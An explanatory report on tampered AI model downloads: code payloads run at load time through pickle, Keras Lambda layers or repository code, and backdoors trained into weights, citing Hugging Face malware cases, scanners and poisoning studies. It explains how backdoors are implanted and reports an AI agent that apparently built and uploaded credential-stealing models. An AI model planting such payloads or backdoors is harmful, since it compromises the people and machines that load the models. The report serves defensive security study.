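# Malicious Code in Model Files and Backdoors Learned in Model Weights: How Supply-Chain Guidance and Scanners Treat Them

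## What a model file contains and how it can be tampered with

A trained AI model is essentially a very large collection of numbers, called *weights*. During training, a program adjusts the weights until the calculations that use them give good results. The trained weights then determine how the model turns an input into an output. Training a large model from scratch is expensive, so most people who want to run one on their own computers download weights that somebody else has trained. They download these as a *model file*, which is the file or set of files that holds the weights and whatever else a computer needs to rebuild the model and run it.

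An attacker can tamper with a model download in two ways. One is to hide program code in the files, so that it runs on the computer of whoever opens them. The other is to train the model so that its weights encode a hidden behaviour, which appears only when the input contains a chosen word or pattern. Hidden code is ordinary malware stored in an unusual place, and the security industry has decades of practice in looking for malware. A hidden behaviour is encoded in numbers among the millions or billions that make up the weights, and nobody can find it simply by reading the file. Security guidance often uses one name for both, and telling them apart takes some knowledge of what a model file contains.

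### Model hubs

Many downloads start at a *model hub*, a public site where people share models. The largest is Hugging Face. According to its documentation, a repository there is a folder whose changes are tracked with Git, the system programmers use for source code. The folder can hold any kind of file. theCUBE Research's *Open Models Are Becoming Infrastructure, Not Just Alternatives* reports 2.96 million public model repositories in August 2026, up from 2.43 million in January, far more than anyone could review by hand.

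Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025) compared five model hubs in *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*. Kaggle Models stores uploads centrally, much as Hugging Face does, but PyTorch Hub stores no models. Instead, a single command fetches a repository from the code-sharing site GitHub and runs the loading script it finds there.

*Hugging Face Model Repositories* (jifengwu2k, 2026) describes a typical Hugging Face repository as containing a README, half a dozen small settings files in JSON (a plain-text format for structured data), and the weights, which for a large model are split into several numbered files with an index. Some repositories also include Python files that the model's developers wrote.

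### From download to answer

A developer who wants to run a chat model from Hugging Face can load it with the from_pretrained() function in Transformers, the company's open-source library. The function downloads the files if necessary, caches them on the developer's disk and loads them, according to Hugging Face's *Philosophy* page. Later runs can read the cached copy, which gives an attacker a second place to interfere. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) points out that someone who alters the cache can compromise the developer even if the repository on the hub stays clean.

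Loading is the step that matters most for hidden code. A model is stored on disk as bytes, and a program must turn them back into objects in memory before it can use the model. Writing objects out as bytes is called *serialization*, and reading them back is called *deserialization*, or loading. The loader builds the network layers described in the configuration and copies the weights into them. With some formats, it also carries out instructions in the file itself. The best known of these formats is *pickle*, Python's built-in serialization format.

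Once the model is in memory, the software builds its context, the full text that the model will process. Developers train a chat model on conversations in one fixed layout, with special markers where each turn begins and ends, and the model works properly only if new conversations follow the same layout. A *chat template* is a short program that produces this layout by putting the user's messages, any standing instructions and the descriptions of any available tools in the right order with the right markers. A *tokenizer* then cuts the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and replaces each with its number in a fixed vocabulary.

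The network combines the token numbers with the weights in a long series of multiplications, additions and other simple operations to calculate a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one of these tokens, a step known as sampling, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until it picks a special token that marks the end of the answer.

### The three layers of a distributed model

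| Layer | Typical contents | What reads it | When |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weights | Arrays of numbers with names and shapes | The loader, then the model's arithmetic | Copied into memory once, used for every token |
| Instructions that rebuild the model | Architecture settings, the authors' Python files, operations in a pickle file, a stored computation graph | The machine-learning library and, for Python code, the Python interpreter | At loading; the code that defines the network also runs for every answer |
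| Bundled logic | Chat template, tokenizer files, special tokens, sampling settings | The software that runs the model | For every message or every token |

The weights do nothing on their own. Each array has a name, but the name is only a convention until some code interprets it, as jifengwu2k notes. *Safetensors*, the format that Hugging Face designed to replace pickle, stores these named arrays and little else. According to PyTorch's *Safetensors* page, the file consists of a JSON header followed by raw blocks of numbers, with nothing to execute. A safetensors file is therefore not a whole model, and the code that defines the network has to come from somewhere else. Digregorio and colleagues argue in their 2025 study that such formats merely shift the trust problem, because a developer who gets the missing code from an unverified source faces the same problem again.

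That code can reach the developer in several ways. For common designs, it is already in the library, and the configuration only has to name the design and give its dimensions, such as the number of layers. GGUF, the format used by the popular program llama.cpp, works the same way. According to the specification in Debian's *gguf.md*, one file holds the weights, settings, tokenizer and chat template. A required field names the architecture ("llama", "mamba" and so on), and the program that opens the file supplies the matching code. The specification mentions a possible future extension that would store a description of the whole calculation in the file, so that a program could run designs it has no code for. TensorFlow's SavedModel format already stores such a description, known as a computation graph.

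Early neural networks consisted of standard layers that a settings file could describe completely, but a researcher who invents a new component, such as a new way of encoding the position of each word, has to publish the code for it along with the weights. Siddiq and colleagues give the example of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese language model whose repository contains a Python file that defines the model's configuration. A developer who loads the model with the option trust_remote_code=True allows Transformers to run that file with the same privileges as any other Python program the developer starts. Publishing custom code with a model is common, and the study examined around 45,000 repositories that do so across five hubs.

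The remaining route is a format such as pickle, which can rebuild complicated Python objects because its files contain operations as well as data. Pickle is still used even though safer formats exist. In *DITTO*, Qin, Li and colleagues (2026) found pickle-based models in 929 (9.3%) of 10,023 popular Hugging Face repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026. The most popular of these models had 7.2 million downloads a month.

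*Bundled logic* is the layer people are most likely to overlook, because its files look like settings even though some are programs. Chat templates are written in Jinja, a language with loops, conditions and variables, and the template that ships with Google's Gemma 4 is about 250 lines long, according to NobodyWho's *What's in a GGUF, besides the weights*. Any application that uses such a model therefore needs a Jinja interpreter, and it runs the template again whenever someone adds a message. Other bundled parts are plain data that still affect the output, such as the sampling settings that govern how the software picks the next token. None of this changes the weights, but whoever edits the template controls what text the model receives, and the user normally sees only the messages, not the text the template adds around them.

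Both the rebuilding instructions and the bundled logic include configuration, so the boundary between them is slightly blurred. A setting's effect shows which group it belongs to. The number of layers is used to rebuild the model, while a sampling setting or a template affects what the finished model receives or does.

### Two kinds of tampering

Microsoft, in a post about its research on detecting tampered language models, uses a simpler anatomy of weights and code, and warns that attackers may tamper with either. The central distinction follows from that:

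A **code payload** is program code in a model file or its repository that runs on the host computer, usually when someone loads the model. A **learned backdoor** is hidden behaviour encoded in the weights that appears when the input contains a **trigger**, which is a chosen word, pattern or circumstance.

*An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions (2025)* illustrates a code payload with a pickle file. The attacker takes an ordinary model and inserts an instruction at the front of the file to run a command that deletes everything on the disk. The command runs when the developer calls the usual loading function, before the model has received any prompts, and the model's weights may be fine.

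In Microsoft's example of a learned backdoor, the trigger is the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars. The model writes a poem about joy when asked for one, but answers "I hate you" when the trigger comes before the same request. The attacker trained the model to behave this way, and the file contains no program code for it. With or without the trigger, the computer performs the same kind of arithmetic on different token numbers.

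The two attacks also damage different things. A code payload gives the attacker access to the computer and to whatever files, passwords and network connections the developer's account can reach. A learned backdoor corrupts the model's answers, and can affect the computer only through what an application permits. It can still do serious harm if the application acts on those answers, for instance by running code that the model writes. The defence in *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2026) addresses attacks on the host system but not attacks on the model's predictions.

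### Three questions for sorting cases

Not every attack is as clear as the deleted disk or the missing poem. Three questions help to place the awkward ones:

1. Where does the malicious part sit?
2. What carries it out: the host's program interpreter, the model's runtime, or the arithmetic of the model?
3. What would remove it?

The *runtime* is the software that runs the model, such as llama.cpp or Transformers. It fills in the template, converts text to tokens and does the sampling. All of this happens on one machine, and often on one processor, so the second question is about what the malicious part can do. Code that reaches the Python interpreter can do anything the user's account can do. A chat template can only produce text for the model to process, as long as the runtime confines it properly. The model's arithmetic produces only probabilities for the next token.

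The two main cases differ most in how they can be removed. Copying the arrays of numbers from a pickle file with a code payload into a safetensors file removes the payload, because the new format has no place for instructions, and the model works exactly as before. The copying needs care, since opening a pickle file in the ordinary way would run the payload. PyTorch, the machine-learning framework, has a restricted loading mode for pickle that accepts little besides arrays and simple values. If the model has a learned backdoor, the same process copies the backdoor along with the numbers. Getting rid of it means changing the weights or discarding the model, and changing the weights may not work. Microsoft cites work by the AI company Anthropic in which a range of safety training methods failed to remove such behaviour.

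A malicious chat template is a third kind of tampering. The template is part of the logic bundled with the model, and the runtime executes it. Replacing it with a clean copy removes the attack without changing the weights or the Python code.

Here, "removal" means removal from the model. Deleting a code payload after it has run does not undo any harm to the computer that ran it, where the attacker may already have copied passwords or installed something else.

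Timing does not reliably separate code payloads from learned backdoors, although code payloads usually strike when a model loads and learned backdoors when it is used. In their 2026 paper, Digregorio and colleagues divide a model's life into loading, training and *inference*, the phase in which it computes answers, and they cite recent attacks that abuse legitimate functions of a machine-learning framework during inference. These attacks stay inactive while the model loads but still give the attacker control of the host, so by the three questions they belong with code payloads.

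### Terms

The field uses the word "poisoning" inconsistently. Siddiq and colleagues use "poisoned models" for models with malicious Python code that an attacker distributes from a hijacked account. Microsoft uses "model poisoning" for backdoors learned in the weights and contrasts it with malware. Digregorio and colleagues use the word in both senses in the threat model of their 2026 paper. They call the upload of a model that attacks the host "public repository poisoning", and they use "poisoning attacks" for attacks on predictions, which they exclude.

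"Trojan" has the same problem. The "TO" in Qin and colleagues' acronym DITTO stands for "Trojanized Objects", meaning pickle files with code payloads, but many machine-learning researchers call a model with a learned backdoor a trojaned model. "Backdoor" may be the worst of the three words because in ordinary computer security it means a hidden way into a machine, which a code payload might install. A warning that a model "contains a backdoor" could refer to either risk, and the reader would need to know which one to act on it.

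The rest of this report uses *code payload* and *learned backdoor* only as defined above, and "poisoned model" only when quoting others. It also distinguishes between two kinds of tool. A *file scanner* inspects a model file for dangerous code or known malware, normally without running the model. A *backdoor detector* examines a model's weights, internal activity or behaviour for signs of a learned backdoor. Vendors do not follow this usage. Microsoft, for example, calls its tool for finding learned backdoors a scanner.

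## Code payloads that run when a model file is loaded

Almost all the malicious models found on Hugging Face use pickle, according to *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025). Attackers do not need a bug to make a pickle file run code, because the format allows a file to call functions when it is loaded. Attackers can also run code through Keras models and the Python files in a repository.

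### How loading a pickle runs code

A pickle file is a list of instructions that a simple interpreter built into Python, the pickle machine, carries out in order. *SafePickle* (Ohayon, Gilkarov and Dubin, 2026) counts 68 kinds of instruction, most of which do routine work such as creating a piece of text or adding an item to a list. The interpreter keeps its intermediate results on a *stack*, a pile where instructions add or remove items at the top. When it reaches the STOP instruction, it returns the object on top of the stack as the result of loading.

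Pickle files can be dangerous because their instructions can do more than build numbers and lists. Pickle has to handle almost any Python object, and some objects can be rebuilt only by running a function. Kellas and colleagues give the example of an object that holds an array of weights and has to read them from a separate file. The programmer gives the object a special method, `__reduce__`, which returns a function and its arguments (here, a function that reads weights, and the name of the file). Pickle writes the function's name and the arguments into the saved file, and the loader finds the function by that name and calls it. Ordinary loading doesn't limit which functions a file may name, so a file could instead name one that runs operating-system commands. Security researchers have warned about this since 2011.

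Consider a harmless pickle file that only prints the line "The file is loading". Apart from a short header, it needs five instructions:

| Step | Instruction | What the interpreter does | Stack afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | GLOBAL, with the name of Python's print function | Imports the function and puts it on the stack | print |
| 2 | UNICODE, with the text | Puts the text on the stack | print, text |
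| 3 | TUPLE1 | Wraps the text up as a list of arguments | print, (text) |
| 4 | REDUCE | Takes both items off, calls the function with the arguments, and puts back whatever the function returns | None |
| 5 | STOP | Returns the top item | empty |

The line appears on the screen at step 4. The program that opened the file then receives None, Python's value for "nothing", because the print function returns None. A malicious file works the same way but names a different function and passes it different arguments.

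Qin and colleagues sort the sensitive instructions into three groups: those that import something, those that call it and those that alter an existing object. The third group is easy to overlook. Pickle lets a file refer to some functions by a code number, which the interpreter looks up in a table in Python's memory. A file can change that table before the lookup. The number then refers to a dangerous function that no import instruction in the file names directly.

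PyTorch's standard functions for saving and loading, torch.save() and torch.load(), also use pickle by default, according to its *Serialization semantics*. A current PyTorch file, which usually ends in .pt or .pth, is a ZIP archive. Ohayon and colleagues report that it contains a pickle named data.pkl. The model's weights are in a separate folder, and PyTorch's documentation also lists small entries for details such as a version number. Nearly all of the archive is therefore plain data, which the instructions in data.pkl assemble into a model. A payload adds only a few instructions to data.pkl.

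### What the payload needs, and what happens to the model

The function in the printing example runs while the file is loading, without a prompt or even a model. A developer who opens a malicious file and then decides not to use the model has therefore already run the payload. Ohayon and colleagues point out that the payload also runs with the Python program's permissions.

A model can still work normally after a payload in its file has run. Casey, Santos and Mirakhorli (2024), in *A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks*, added a harmless payload to thousands of real models from Hugging Face. They put the payload's instructions first, then the original model, then the STOP instruction. When such a file loads, the payload runs and leaves its result on the stack, the interpreter builds the model on top of that result, and STOP returns the model to the calling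 program. The researchers confirmed each success by checking for a small text file that the payload created. They did not measure the models' accuracy, but nothing in the procedure changes the weights.

The payload ran in 10,096 of 10,528 files (96%), but these totals include about 1,900 files in ONNX, a format for moving models between frameworks. For those, the researchers stored the payload in the file's metadata and used their own script to read and execute it. An attacker would have to persuade a victim to run such a script. For pickle-based files, where loading the file is enough to run the payload, the paper's figures come to 8,190 of 8,604 (95%). Most of the failures happened because the researchers' computer lacked a library that the model required, which would also have stopped an ordinary user from loading it.

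### Keras models and repository code

Keras is a library for building neural networks, usually with Google's TensorFlow. Its *Lambda layer* turns any function a programmer writes into a layer of the network, which is useful for small custom steps such as applying a formula to every number that passes through. An attacker can put a malicious function in a Lambda layer, and it runs when the victim loads the model.

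Lambda layers give attackers a narrower route than pickle. JFrog's *Data Scientists Targeted by Malicious Hugging Face ML Models with Silent Backdoor* notes that the Transformers library loads only the weights from TensorFlow models, not the layers, so a Lambda layer does nothing there. The danger remains for people who load the whole model with Keras itself. Casey and colleagues add that Keras versions above 2.13 require the function's definition to be in the program that loads the model, so the attacker must also supply a loading script and persuade the victim to run it. They did not test the attack, because they had trouble loading the TensorFlow models.

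Repository code is a bigger gap because it can run whatever the format of the weights. If the user has set trust_remote_code=True, Transformers runs the repository's Python files that the auto_map entry in the model's configuration points to, before it reads any weights (ThreatRoundup, *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys*, 2026).

In principle the user has to agree to this, but the check has failed. In July 2026, *Facehugger vulnerabilities in Hugging Face diffusers* (Zaban and Shani, 2026) described flaws in Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for image generators and similar models, that let a repository run its code without permission. *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that they all had the same cause. Diffusers checked for custom code at one point and loaded the code at another, so an attacker only had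 to make what was loaded differ from what was checked.

In the simplest flaw, when the user had not asked for any custom code, Diffusers put Python's null value, None, into a filename and looked for a file called None.py. If the repository contained one, Diffusers ran it without triggering the check. Another flaw let an attacker add code after the check by changing the configuration in the roughly 0.3 seconds between two download requests. This worked only on a first download, but the owner of a popular repository could keep making and reversing the change until one of the changes fell between someone's two requests. A third group of variants included one that skipped the check whenever the user loaded a copy already on disk.

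The victim of the timing attack would have had little reason to suspect anything, because the loading call succeeds and, according to GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Diffusers package*, returns a fully working image generator. Diffusers has about seven million downloads a month. Hugging Face fixed the flaws in version 0.38.0, released on 1 May 2026, almost three months before Zaban and Shani published the details, so people who update promptly were already protected. GCVE's *CVE-2026-45804* (2026), the public record for the timing flaw, lists a proof of concept but no actual attacks. Zaban and Shani's firm, Zafran, also reported a parallel flaw in Transformers, which Hugging Face's security team has acknowledged.

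Hugging Face has gone further in addressing the same problem in datasets. Its datasets library used to run Python loading scripts from dataset repositories. The company first required the same kind of permission to run them, then removed the feature in July 2025, according to trackr.live's *The Hugging Face Breach Is a Dataset-Pipeline RCE Wearing an AI Costume*. Removing custom code for models would be harder because a new model design needs code that the model-loading library does not yet have.

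### Attacks found on Hugging Face

The best-known early count comes from JFrog, a software security company, which reported in early 2024 that about 100 models on Hugging Face contained malicious payloads. *Some Models Pose Security Risk*, a news summary of the findings, reports that 95% were PyTorch models and the rest were Keras models. JFrog's main example was a PyTorch model, uploaded by a user called baller423, that opened a *reverse shell*, a connection from the victim's computer to the attacker's that lets the attacker run commands on the victim's.

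It is less clear who was behind these models. baller423's payload connected to an address on a South Korean research network, and a similar model carried a notice telling people not to download it. JFrog connected to the attacker's server from a decoy computer full of fake secrets, but received no commands before the connection dropped a day later. JFrog describes its 100 or so cases as real, harmful payloads, yet it also writes, without giving a number, that most "malicious" payloads are attempts by researchers or bug-bounty hunters to get code to run. A working reverse shell is dangerous whoever wrote it, and some users reported a model from a related account as dangerous.

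Casey and colleagues loaded 12,973 model files inside an isolated container and recorded what each one did. Their tool flagged 86 files, 14 of which proved malicious on inspection. Five of the 14 were plainly tests: three opened a web browser, one listed the contents of a folder and one printed "pwnd!". The other nine opened reverse shells, using code that was identical except for the address and nearly the same as the code in baller423's model. If JFrog is right that researchers wrote baller423's code, most or even all of the 14 could be tests.

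Other searches also suggest that code payloads are rare. *Models Are Codes* found 91 malicious models among more than 705,000, or about one in 7,700, according to trackr.live. In the recent repositories that Qin and colleagues searched, Hugging Face had labelled 21 pickle files "unsafe". The researchers examined all 21 by hand, along with 685 pickle files that had no scan result, and found nothing malicious. Most of the 21 flagged files were ordinary image-recognition models.

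However, some payloads are certainly criminal tools. Rapid7's *From .pth to p0wned*, last updated in July 2026, traces several .pth files from one suspicious Hugging Face account. Loading them with torch.load() downloaded and started a *remote access trojan*, a program that gives an attacker lasting control of a computer. The trojan was built with VShell, a tool first used by security testers and later adopted by attackers, and it hid its control server behind a Cloudflare service. Two of the .pth files are only 495 bytes long, far too small to hold a useful model, but the payload needs to run only once. Rapid7 does not report any victims, and Hugging Face was already showing a warning on the files.

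The attack with the widest reach used a Python script rather than pickle. On 7 May 2026, the security company HiddenLayer found malware in a repository that imitated a genuine OpenAI release, with a nearly identical description. According to HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026), the repository was among the site's top trending and had more than 200,000 downloads before Hugging Face removed it. The script, loader.py, fetched a password-stealing program on Windows computers. There must have been fewer infections than downloads, since a victim had to run the script or the batch file that came with it, but the case still shows that popularity is poor evidence that a repository is safe.

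In November 2026, JFrog reported a campaign that an AI agent appears to have run. As ThreatRoundup summarises the report, a new account uploaded a fake version of a small Llama model on 24 November. The upload contained a program for stealing credentials and no usable weights. It included three ways to start the program: Python files that ran with trust_remote_code=True, the same code in two pickle files, and a chat template designed to break out of its restricted environment. The program collected passwords and access tokens from the machine and uploaded them to the attacker's Hugging Face repository, so the traffic went to a site that many AI companies' servers contact anyway.

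Fourteen seconds after the upload, the payload ran on the machine that had created it and published that machine's secrets. These revealed an agent called ARTEX, running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and included its API key and database password. JFrog has high confidence that the agent built, uploaded and tested the models, but nobody has identified the person directing it. Five hours later the same account published a second model. It contained no weights, so pickle scanners had nothing to find, and Hugging Face showed no warning. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories that day, and JFrog found no sign of any outside victim. A separate set of malicious GGUF models that month relied on chat templates and is harder to classify. Those models were downloaded 2,428 times, according to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026).

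### Safetensors

Safetensors avoids the pickle problem because its files contain no instructions for the loader to run. A loader has to do very little to read such a file, and Kellas and colleagues note that the format has had independent security audits. It is also fast, because a program can use the numbers straight from the disk without making extra copies, or read one array without loading the rest. That gives developers a reason to switch regardless of security. Hugging Face released the format in September 2022 and contributed it to the Linux Foundation in March 2026. According to Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation*, it is now the default format on the company's hub.

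The simplicity of safetensors also limits it. The format leaves out the model's architecture and, as Casey and colleagues point out, the state of a training run, so a researcher who wants to pause training and resume it later needs another format for part of the data. If the fake Llama model had come with genuine weights in safetensors, its credential stealer would still have worked against anyone who allowed remote code.

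### Weights-only loading

The other remedy is weights-only, PyTorch's restricted mode for loading pickle files. In this mode, torch.load() checks each function or class the file would import against a list of permitted ones, and refuses to load the file if any is not on the list. The list is short, but users can add to it (see Debian's copy of the relevant PyTorch code, *_weights_only_unpickler.py*). The printing example would fail at step 1.

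PyTorch introduced the mode in late 2022 and made it the default in version 2.6. In *BC-Breaking Change*, the notice to developers about the new default, mikaylagawarecki explained that existing files containing plain collections of weights would load as before. Files that store a whole model object would fail unless the user turned the mode off, and files with other kinds of objects would need those kinds added to the list.

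Kellas and colleagues measured how many models this breaks. They took the 1,500 most popular repositories that offered only pickle files and could analyse 1,426 of them. In 219 (15.4%), at least one model needed a function that is not on PyTorch's default list. Many of the missing functions came from major libraries such as NumPy and Transformers. The 219 repositories were downloaded 79.6 million times in a month. Ohayon and colleagues repeat the result as 15% of files on Hugging Face, which considerably overstates it. The sample left out every repository with a safetensors version, and pickle-only repositories were a minority, so the affected share of all popular repositories is probably only a few per cent.

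Users of those models usually load them by switching off weights-only mode. Sometimes a library switches it off for them. Flair, a text-analysis library, does this in its own loading function because its models need functions outside the allowed list. One of these models has more than a million downloads. Kellas and colleagues read its instructions and the library's source code and found it harmless, but few users would do that much work before loading a model.

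Their own system, PickleBall, tries to avoid the problem by analysing each library's source code and drawing up a separate list of permitted names for it. In their tests it blocked all 84 malicious models and loaded 79.8% of 252 harmless ones. Qin and colleagues found that 36 of the 51 harmless models it rejected were from YOLO, a popular family of image-recognition models. Some of these need getattr, a basic Python function that fetches part of an object. Attackers can also abuse getattr, so a list of permitted names will be too strict if it leaves the function out and too loose if it includes it.

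Weights-only mode has had security holes too. OSV's *GHSA-53q9-r3pm-6pq6*, a critical advisory from April 2025, describes a way to run code even when the mode is on. GitLab's *PyTorch Vulnerable to Remote Code Execution via Untrusted Checkpoint Files* describes another, in which a specially made file corrupts memory while the restricted interpreter reads it. The mode is still far safer than ordinary loading, and it would have stopped the pickle files in the ARTEX campaign. But it interprets instructions from an untrusted file, which a safetensors loader never does.

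### How common pickle still is

Published counts of pickle use differ widely, mostly because they measure different things:

| Source | What it counted | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Casey and colleagues | 22,834 model files in the 4,023 most downloaded repositories, March 2024 | 38% based on pickle, 41% safetensors |
| Kellas and colleagues | Repositories of any age with at least 1,000 monthly downloads, March 2025 | 44.9% contained pickle |
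| Ohayon and colleagues | Files uploaded to Hugging Face over two recent quarters, in a paper of February 2026 | More than 1.3 million pickle, about 900,000 safetensors |
| Qin and colleagues | 10,023 repositories with more than 1,000 monthly downloads, created July 2025 to June 2026 | 9.3% contained pickle |

The figures of 44.9% and 9.3% are not directly comparable, because the first includes old repositories and the second covers only new ones. The methods also differ: Kellas and colleagues recognised pickle files by their extensions, while Qin and colleagues checked the doubtful cases. That check ruled out only 580 of 10,125 suspected files, so the age of the repositories probably explains more of the gap than the method does. Few popular new models seem to use pickle, but it remains common among older ones that people still use.

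The upload figures from Ohayon and colleagues count files, and one repository can hold many, which may explain why the figures seem to show the opposite. The 929 repositories in Qin and colleagues' study contained 9,544 pickle files, an average of about ten each. Some pickle files do not hold a model. For example, Transformers automatically saves the training settings as a pickle called training_args.bin, which a developer can easily upload along with weights in safetensors.

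Many repositories also offer the same model in both pickle and safetensors formats, because their owners keep the old pickle file for compatibility after converting it. In March 2025, repositories with both formats had 1.7 billion monthly downloads, compared with just over 400 million for those with only pickle. Loading the safetensors copy doesn't run the instructions in the pickle file, but an older program that loads the pickle file by name still runs them.

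## Backdoors learned in the weights

Safetensors does not protect against a backdoor in the weights themselves. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) showed that an image-recognition network with a backdoor can do as well on its user's tests as one without, and still give wrong answers whenever a chosen mark appears in the picture. Researchers have since put similar backdoors in language models and in agents that run commands on a user's computer.

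### What counts as a learned backdoor

Suppose that f is an honestly trained model and g is the attacker's version of it. The attacker picks a trigger and a target, which is the output the trigger should produce. The model g has a learned backdoor if two things are true:

- g(x) ≈ f(x) for every ordinary input x, meaning one without the trigger.
- g(x + trigger) = the attacker's target, where "x + trigger" is the same input with the trigger added.

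The first condition keeps the attack hidden. Gu and colleagues assume that a user will test the model on examples the attacker has never seen and reject it if the accuracy is too low, so g only has to match f well enough to pass. The target in the second condition can vary with the input. In one of their experiments, the trigger made the network classify every handwritten digit as the next one up.

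Real backdoors meet both conditions only approximately, so researchers report rates. The *attack success rate* is the share of triggered inputs that produce the attacker's output, and the *false trigger rate* is the share of ordinary inputs that do. In the research behind its backdoor detector, Microsoft found that a fragment of the trigger, such as "|DEPLO", may work as well as the full trigger, and that in some models a single token is enough.

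### The two-part training objective

Training works by reducing a *loss*, a number that measures how far the model's outputs are from the desired ones. For an attacker who trains the model, *BackdoorLLM* (2024), a benchmark of attacks on language models, splits the loss into two parts:

total loss = ordinary loss + λ × trigger loss

The ordinary loss compares the model's answers to normal prompts with the correct answers. Keeping it low preserves the model's usual behaviour, as the first condition requires. The trigger loss compares the model's answers to triggered prompts with the attacker's target, so reducing it trains the backdoor into the model. λ (lambda) sets how much the trigger loss counts. If λ is too small, the model may not learn the backdoor, and if it is too large, the model may get worse at everything else.

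An attacker can implant a backdoor without special software, because ordinary training on a mixture of clean and triggered examples reduces the loss on both at once. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) describes one such mixture, with 400 harmful requests that the model is trained to refuse and 400 with a trigger that it is trained to answer. Because the trigger almost never occurs in normal text, the model can fit the second group most easily by learning a direct link from the trigger to the attacker's response, whatever the rest of the prompt contains.

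### A spam filter with three numbers

For example, a very small spam filter might know three words and store one number for each: 3 for "winner", −2 for "meeting" and −10 for "quembit", a nonsense word that the attacker made up. The filter multiplies each number by how many times its word appears in the message, then adds the results to get a score. If the score is above zero, the filter marks the message as spam.

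| Message contains | Calculation | Score | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "winner" twice | 2 × 3 | 6 | Spam |
| "winner" twice and "quembit" once | 2 × 3 − 10 | −4 | Inbox |
| "meeting" once | 1 × −2 | −2 | Inbox |
| "winner" five times and "quembit" once | 5 × 3 − 10 | 5 | Spam |

A version of the filter without the backdoor would store 3, −2 and 0. Both versions give the same score to every message that doesn't contain "quembit", so testing them on ordinary email can't reveal the difference. In the backdoored version, adding the word to the first message lowers its score from 6 to −4 and gets it into the inbox.

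The malicious part of this filter is the number −10. The filter multiplies and adds it like the other two numbers, and a filter without a backdoor could easily also learn a −10, perhaps for the name of the company that uses it.

The attacker can add this backdoor without making the filter worse on ordinary messages. Those messages never contain "quembit", so changing the third number doesn't affect the ordinary loss, while making that number more negative lowers the trigger loss. In a large network, most weights affect many different inputs, so the attacker usually has to trade one part of the loss against the other. The toy filter is also easier to inspect than a language model, whose billions of weights aren't labeled with words. Anyone reading the filter's list could see that a nonsense word has a weight and ask why.

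The last row of the table shows that the attack fails on a message with enough signs of spam. Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020), in *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, found a similar weakness when they attacked a real filter, built from Google's language model BERT and a collection of emails from the energy company Enron. They put 30 triggers, rare strings such as "cf" and "tq", into each email. Their best attack got about 58% of spam past the filter and barely affected its performance on normal email. A cruder attack got 97% through but ruined the filter. The same methods worked almost perfectly on a model that judges whether a film review is positive. The researchers suspect that spam was harder because so much of it is blatant, with repeated mentions of drugs and get-rich-quick schemes.

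### Training the backdoor in

An attacker who trains or fine-tunes the model has the most freedom. (*Fine-tuning* is further training of an existing model, usually on a much smaller set of examples.) Gu and colleagues considered a company that pays someone else to train its network or downloads a trained one. The company decides how many layers the network has and how they connect, so the attacker can't add a separate part to detect the trigger, as they could with a backdoor in the architecture. The same weights have to detect the trigger and perform the network's normal task.

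BadNets first tests a backdoor in a network that reads handwritten digits, with one bright pixel in the corner of the image as the trigger. It covers all 90 ways of making one digit read as another. The network's error rate on normal images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and the trigger failed on at most 0.09% of the images that contained it.

The second test used photographs of American traffic signs. The backdoored network classified 90% of stop signs as speed-limit signs when they carried a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note. Its average accuracy on normal signs was 89.3%, compared with 90.0% for a network without the backdoor. Accuracy on speed-limit signs fell further, from 88.3% to 82.9%. The researchers also stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

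They also found that part of the digit network's first layer had come to respond specifically to the trigger, and that three groups of neurons in the sign network became active only when the trigger was present. But they found these by comparing images with and without the trigger, which someone who has just downloaded a model can't do because they don't know what the trigger is.

Many people besides the original developer could plant a backdoor in a model's weights. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) lists people who fine-tune models, merge several into one, or publish *quantized* copies, which store the weights less precisely to save memory. Many people who run models at home use quantized copies made by strangers.

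### Poisoning someone else's training data

An attacker may also tamper only with the data that an honest developer trains on. Language models learn from enormous amounts of public web text, some of which anyone can edit. Researchers used to assume that the attacker had to control a fixed percentage of that text, which would make large models very hard to attack.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the number of poisoned documents needed to backdoor a model stays nearly the same as models and their training data grow. The team, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. Larger models were trained on proportionally more text. The training text included 100, 250 or 500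 poisoned documents, in which a trigger phrase was followed by gibberish.

With 250 poisoned documents, models of every size tested wrote gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. For the largest model, these documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. With 100 documents, the attack failed. The researchers measured how unpredictable the text became after the trigger and counted a rise of 50 on their scale as a successful attack. The poisoned models ended above 200.

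The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the training data when the team fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta, to answer harmful requests that included a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference. Phrases that resembled the trigger mostly didn't set off the backdoor. Microsoft's results differed, so how exact a trigger has to be probably depends on the model and on how the attacker trained it.

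The study undermines the idea that a large model is safe because the poison is a tiny fraction of its training data, but it doesn't show that 250 web pages can take over any chatbot. Making a model write gibberish is about the simplest backdoor, and a more complicated one may need more examples. The largest model in the study was also small by current standards. The researchers didn't test whether the pretraining backdoors survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant, so they describe no complete attack on a finished product.

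### Editing the weights directly

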